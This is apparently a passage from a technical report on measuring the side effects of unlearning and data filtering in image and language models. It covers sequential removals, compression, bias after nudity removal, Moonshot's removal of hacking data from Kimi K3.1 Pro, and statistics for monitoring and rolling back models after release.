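| Method | Nudity removed, I2P (%) | Nudity removed, HUB in English (%) | Nudity removed, HUB in other languages (%) | Closest words drawn correctly (%) |
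|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | 60.9 |
| Receler | 95.0 | 68 | 79 | 32.7 |
| ESD | 93.0 | 57 | 57 | 12.4 |
| MACE | 89.5 | 23 | −3 | 13.3 |
| UCE | 93.5 | 0 | 9 | 57.1 |

UCE removed almost nothing in HUB, so it's no surprise that it did little damage there. Combining that damage score with its removal score from I2P makes UCE seem to remove concepts thoroughly with little damage. MACE also removed little but drew only 13% of the closest words correctly, so weak removal doesn't guarantee that a model can still draw those words.

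Differences other than the prompts may explain some of the gap. HUB's scores for image quality and the closest words are identical for nudity and disturbing images, which suggests that Moon and colleagues made one edit per method to cover several kinds of unsafe image, and this could have weakened the effect on nudity. The I2P test may also exaggerate removal. The original model produced nudity for all 200 prompts, and if the researchers chose the prompts for that reason, even the original might produce some clothed figures on a second run.

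None of the tests described so far used a random sample of ordinary prompts from a working product. The neutral rewrites from the same nudity experiment come closest to testing spillover on real prompts, because they keep much of what real users wrote.

With prompts in other languages, ESD and Receler removed the target concept about as well as they did in English, or better, while MACE had no effect. This may be because MACE edits how the model responds to particular word vectors, and a Spanish or German prompt produces different ones. HUB's multilingual score covers only the target concept, so it doesn't show whether unlearning also worsened the outputs for harmless prompts in those languages.

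To check whether retain test results hold in other languages, an evaluator can translate the test and have a fluent speaker check the translation. The original model also needs its own score in each language, since it may already be weaker outside English. The gibberish that a language model produces in response to the word "Challenger" after RMU would probably recur in any language that spells the name the same way, but damage tied to an English sentence form might disappear in translation.

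### Many removals in a row

A company that handles deletion requests will edit the same model repeatedly. Most experiments remove either one target from a fresh copy of the model or several targets together. MACE can remove up to 100 concepts at once, and *Forget-It-All* includes a test that removes five artists' styles at once. Neither result shows what happens when a company handles a fifth request on a model it has already edited for four others.

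Losses too small to cause concern when each removal is tested alone can compound over many removals. If every removal lowers the model's remaining accuracy on distant topics by 1%, the model keeps about 61% of its original accuracy on those topics after 50 removals ($0.99^{50}$).

Many methods protect other knowledge by penalising changes from the model as it was just before the edit, which could make this worse. From the second request onwards, that model is already damaged, so the method preserves the damage too. An evaluator should therefore compare every new version with the original model as well as with the previous version.

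Evidence is mixed on whether models decline steadily as deletions accumulate. Jang and colleagues found that language models performed better after forgetting passages in sequence than after forgetting them all at once. When Peleg and colleagues removed SUITE's four topics in turn, PDU severely damaged general knowledge, while JensUn did almost no damage. A busy deletion service would face far more than four topics, and those scores don't show how quickly PDU's damage built up.

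A test of sequential removal should also recheck the earlier targets, because each new edit changes weights that an earlier edit relied on. Running the same removal requests in two or three different orders would show whether the order affects the result.

### Later fine-tuning and compression

*The Illusion of Unlearning* found that concepts erased from image models came back after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts. Anyone who adapts an unlearned model to a new art style or a company's product photos could therefore revive an erased concept by accident.

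The side effects may shrink at the same time, as they did when Ko and colleagues trained a language model further to repair its knowledge holes. So damage and removal scores measured before fine-tuning may both be too high for the model people end up using.

To separate the effects of unlearning from those of later fine-tuning, an evaluator can fine-tune both the original and the unlearned model on the same harmless data and compare the results. Comparing the fine-tuned unlearned model with the untouched original would mix the two effects.

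Compression rounds weights to a smaller set of values. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression then rounds to the nearest tenth. Both values become 0.5, which erases the edit. A change from 0.54 to 0.56 would instead become a change from 0.5 to 0.6. Rounding can therefore remove some parts of an edit and enlarge others, and we can't predict the effect on neighbours. Developers often release models in compressed form. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, for instance, labels the download as 8-bit. The evaluator should therefore test the exact file that users will get.

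Distillation also reduces the compute needed to run image models, by training a model to produce a picture in a few denoising steps instead of the dozens the original may need. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) develops unlearning for such models. Results from the original model may not hold for the distilled one. MACE, for example, trains mainly on the later steps, and a distilled model has far fewer of them.

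### Long conversations

None of the tests described so far followed a real conversation over many turns. The closest evidence comes from prompts that combine several questions. In WMDP++, adding a few solved examples, even safe ones, to the prompt lowered the RMU model's accuracy on safe biology questions to chance.

Failures could be worse in a conversation, because any gibberish a language model produces becomes part of the text it continues. If each question near the target had a 2% chance of producing gibberish, a user who asked 20 of them would have a 33% chance of getting it at least once. A test with single questions would record a failure rate of only 2%.

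The evaluator should replay whole conversations and record how many turns pass before the first bad answer and whether the model recovers when the subject changes.

### Larger models, video and audio

UCE's results on Flux show that side effects can change with the base model. Deployed language models can also be much larger than the ones tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 80 times as many as Yi-34B, the largest unlearned model in the experiments described so far. Tests on small models can't show whether side effects grow or shrink with size. Larger models might keep concepts further apart, which would reduce side effects, or they might hold more knowledge that depends on the target, which would increase them.

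Video and audio models are even harder to judge. Feng and colleagues sort generative models into text, image, audio and multimodal, with no separate group for video. Neither medium seems to have a test of effects on neighbouring concepts comparable to EraseBench or RippleBench.

Image tests can be adapted for other media, but they will miss anything that unfolds over time. After a developer removes an actor from a video model, other actors' faces might drift from one frame to the next, even if each frame looks fine by itself. After a developer removes one person's voice from a speech model, the evaluator should check whether similar speakers, such as those of the same sex, age and accent, still sound like themselves and whether their words remain clear.

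### Social bias after removing sexual content

Unlearning can change who appears in a model's pictures even when the model still draws every requested object correctly. If the prompt "a doctor at work" produced women half the time before unlearning and a tenth of the time afterward, an accuracy test would record no loss, because every picture still shows a doctor.

*Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning* measured bias in image models after removing sexual and other unsafe content with several methods. Some methods increased existing biases by up to six times. The researchers traced the increase to the synthetic pictures used during unlearning. If most of the people in those pictures belong to one group, the model learns to favour that group while it learns to avoid nudity. They then used Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings with few trials, to find a mix of training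 pictures that balanced safety and fairness.

The sixfold figure is a maximum, and its meaning depends on the starting point. Suppose we measure bias as the distance from an even split between men and women. A model that draws men 52% of the time has a bias of 2 points, and six times that bias would mean drawing men 62% of the time. Starting from 58%, a sixfold increase would mean 98%. An evaluator should report the starting and final shares, because a ratio can make a small shift seem large.

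The unlearning target can also be skewed toward one sex. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced RECE, found that nearly every method it compared removed female nudity more effectively than male nudity. The paper attributes this to Stable Diffusion's tendency to draw women when prompted for nudity. Methods that start from the word "nudity" therefore act mostly on how the model draws women, which could damage harmless pictures of women more than those of men. The paper didn't measure this damage, but an evaluator can by scoring the neutral rewrites separately for each sex.

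*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is a good template for a broader check, although it isn't about unlearning. The researchers wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings, and generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five models. They used a classifier to label the perceived gender of the people in the pictures. They discarded pictures with nobody in them or with people of different genders, which left 2,293,295 of about 3.2 million.

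That leaves roughly 143 usable pictures per prompt and model. The 95% margin of error for comparing an original and an unlearned model on one prompt would be about 12 percentage points, so only large shifts would be detectable. Girrbach and colleagues grouped similar prompts, and an evaluator can do the same to detect smaller shifts.

Evaluators also need to count the discarded pictures. If the original model draws 60 women, 60 men and 30 empty rooms for a prompt, and unlearning replaces half of the women with empty rooms, the share of women among the remaining people falls from 50% to 33%. The share falls because women have vanished, which the evaluator would notice only from the rise in empty rooms.

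### Kimi K3.1 Pro without its hacking data

Leaving material out of training avoids editing the finished model, but it can also have side effects. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI left material out when training Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model grew steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

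Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each task gives the model a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel or Node.js. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%.

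*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts reversed about a sixth of the rise from K3 to the uncut version. The reversal may have been partial because ordinary programming skill is enough for much of the test, as would follow from Barez and colleagues' argument about rebuilt capabilities. K3 may also have learned some of the knowledge before the cuts began.

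Even the 9.5-point drop is uncertain, because the test may be very small. All four scores Constantin gives, including 85.7% for a rival model from DeepSeek, match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19). If the test has 21 tasks, the drop is two tasks. If it has 42, the drop is four, and an exact McNemar test could give a p-value no lower than 0.125. A drop of this size could reach the usual threshold of 0.05 only with at least 63 tasks.

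The uncut version would be an ideal reference model for measuring side effects, since the two versions differ mainly in the removed data. But Moonshot AI appears to have published ordinary coding scores only for the released model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that this model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3.

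These strong results rule out a collapse in coding, but they don't show how much the cuts lowered the scores, if at all. The extra training raised the scores, and the missing data may have lowered them by less. The cuts lowered the Terminal-Bench score by more than 4 points if the uncut version would have reached 70%, but not at all if it would have reached 65%.

Defensive security is a much closer neighbour than general coding, and there seems to be no published score for it. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected older systems, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports. That benefit depends on the skills most likely to suffer from the cuts. A useful test would run both versions on four tasks:

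- find a known flaw in unfamiliar code
- repair it without breaking the program
- explain a security alert to an administrator
- write ordinary software, which the evaluator then checks for new flaws.

The last task matters even to people who never ask about security, because a model trained on less security material might write working programs with more vulnerabilities. Those programs would still pass most coding tests.

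### Controlled filtering and the Stable Diffusion complaints

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a controlled study of filtering in language models, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. It found no loss in unrelated abilities, and the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge. The first result is good evidence that filtering can spare distant knowledge. It may not extend to closely related subjects such as safe virology, because unlearning has often left distant knowledge intact while ruining knowledge close to what was removed.

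Filters can hurt neighbours because they usually discard whole documents. For example, a filter may discard a paper on diagnosing anthrax because one passage describes how to grow the bacterium. Classifier errors add to the loss. If 1% of documents are hazardous, and the filter catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones, about two-thirds of the discarded documents would be harmless. Most of these would probably be close to the target in subject or wording.

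An evaluator can draw a random sample of the discarded documents, set aside the ones that are truly hazardous, and write test questions from the rest. Unlike a list of neighbours from a person or a language model, this sample reflects what the filter actually removed.

Stable Diffusion is the best-known case of suspected damage from filtering. Its developer, Stability AI, filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Users soon complained that the model had become worse at drawing people. Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 the following month and said the original filter had also removed many pictures of people. In 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium often generated people lying on grass with mangled limbs, and many users again blamed filtering.

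The explanation is plausible, since a model trained on fewer pictures of bodies should draw them less well, but nobody seems to have published a controlled test of it. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, so prompts refined on the older version no longer worked the same way. Removing pictures of people in general is also a separate possible cause from removing nudes, and it has a different remedy. An experiment could train three small image models: one on all the pictures, one on the filtered set, and one on the filtered set plus enough clothed people to replace those removed. If the third model drew bodies as well as the first, the problem would be the number of people in the training pictures, not the absence of nudity.

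### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't anticipate everything people will ask, so a developer should keep comparing the two models on a sample of real use.

1. Collect prompts from users who have agreed to it. If there are too few, write synthetic prompts with the same mix of topics, languages and lengths. Keep conversations whole.
2. Run each prompt through the unlearned model once and the original twice, with the same settings as in the product.
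3. Show reviewers pairs of outputs in random order without saying which model produced them. Some pairs should consist of the original's two outputs.
4. For each topic, count the prompts on which only the original did well and those on which only the unlearned model did.

The pairs with two outputs from the original model show how often answers differ by chance. Without them, the developer could mistake ordinary variation for damage.

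If the target is dangerous, the original model should run only in a secure setting, and reviewers shouldn't see its answers about the target. Before the review starts, the developer must also decide which losses are intended. Otherwise, reviewers who don't know about the removal will mark a proper refusal as a fault.

After the release, people who get bad answers about microbiology may stop asking about it, and the topic would then shrink in the sampled traffic when it most needs checking. Replaying prompts from before the release every time the model changes avoids this problem.

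Refusals are easy to count automatically, and a rise on one topic is an early warning. The developer should check whether the model or a separate safety filter produced the refusals, since many products use both. Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test, but they cover only what users notice. Few people would complain about a wrong date like the one NPO's model gave for *Challenger*'s first flight, because it looks normal.

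### Finding a fault that affects 1 prompt in 1,000

If a fault affects a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one case is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault with $p=0.001$,

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.001)}\approx 2{,}995$$

A 99% chance takes 4,603 prompts. If reviewers overlook a fifth of the bad answers, the number for 95% rises from 2,995 to 3,744.

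These figures assume that one bad answer is enough to recognise the fault, as it might be when a model repeats "here" hundreds of times. A wrong date proves much less, because the original model makes mistakes too. The developer then has to show that the unlearned model fails more often. Let $b$ be the share of prompts on which only the original succeeds and $c$ the share on which only the unlearned model does. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, a paired test needs about

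$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

Suppose chance alone makes the two models differ on 1% of prompts in each direction, and the fault adds 0.1% in one direction. Then $b=0.011$ and $c=0.010$, and the test needs about 165,000 prompts. If chance differences affect only 0.1% of prompts in each direction, it needs about 23,500. Few developers can pay people to review that many pairs, and an automatic judge would make errors of its own.

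Sampling by topic makes the task manageable because unlearning damage tends to be concentrated in particular topics. If all the failures are in microbiology, which makes up 1% of traffic, a failure rate of one in 1,000 prompts overall becomes one in 10 within microbiology. A sample of 29 microbiology prompts then has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The paired test needs about 94 microbiology prompts, even allowing for the higher rate of chance differences.

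This works only if the developer knows which topics to sample. Before release, the developer can use ripple curves and adaptive searches to find candidates. The developer still needs a smaller random sample from all other traffic to catch damage in topics nobody thought to watch.

Prompts from the same person or conversation tend to fail together, so 3,000 prompts from 50 users provide much less information than 3,000 from different users.

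### When to roll back

The developer should set the threshold for withdrawing the model before release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the model. One possible rule is to withdraw it if, on any topic it was supposed to retain, the whole 95% confidence interval for the drop in performance after unlearning lies above 2 percentage points. The limit can be stricter where mistakes do more harm, such as in medical advice, and looser for trivia.

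Watching many topics produces false alarms. If a developer checks 50 undamaged topics every week at the 5% level, about two or three will look damaged each week by chance. Requiring a fresh sample to confirm each alarm would cut that to about one false alarm every eight weeks. If the model produces gibberish or collapses on a whole topic, the developer should roll it back without waiting for the second sample.

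Going back to the original model would also bring back the target, so the developer needs a safer fallback, such as an earlier version with milder unlearning or the original model with a filter on its inputs and outputs. Feng and colleagues classify such filtering as non-parametric because it leaves the weights unchanged. The fallback also needs testing for side effects before the release, since a crude filter may block as many safe questions as the unlearned model gets wrong.

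Developers can't roll back open weights, because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Any monitoring has to happen while the developer still controls access. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and API from 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. A gap like that gives a developer up to 12 days of real use to find faults and, if necessary, delay the release of the weights.
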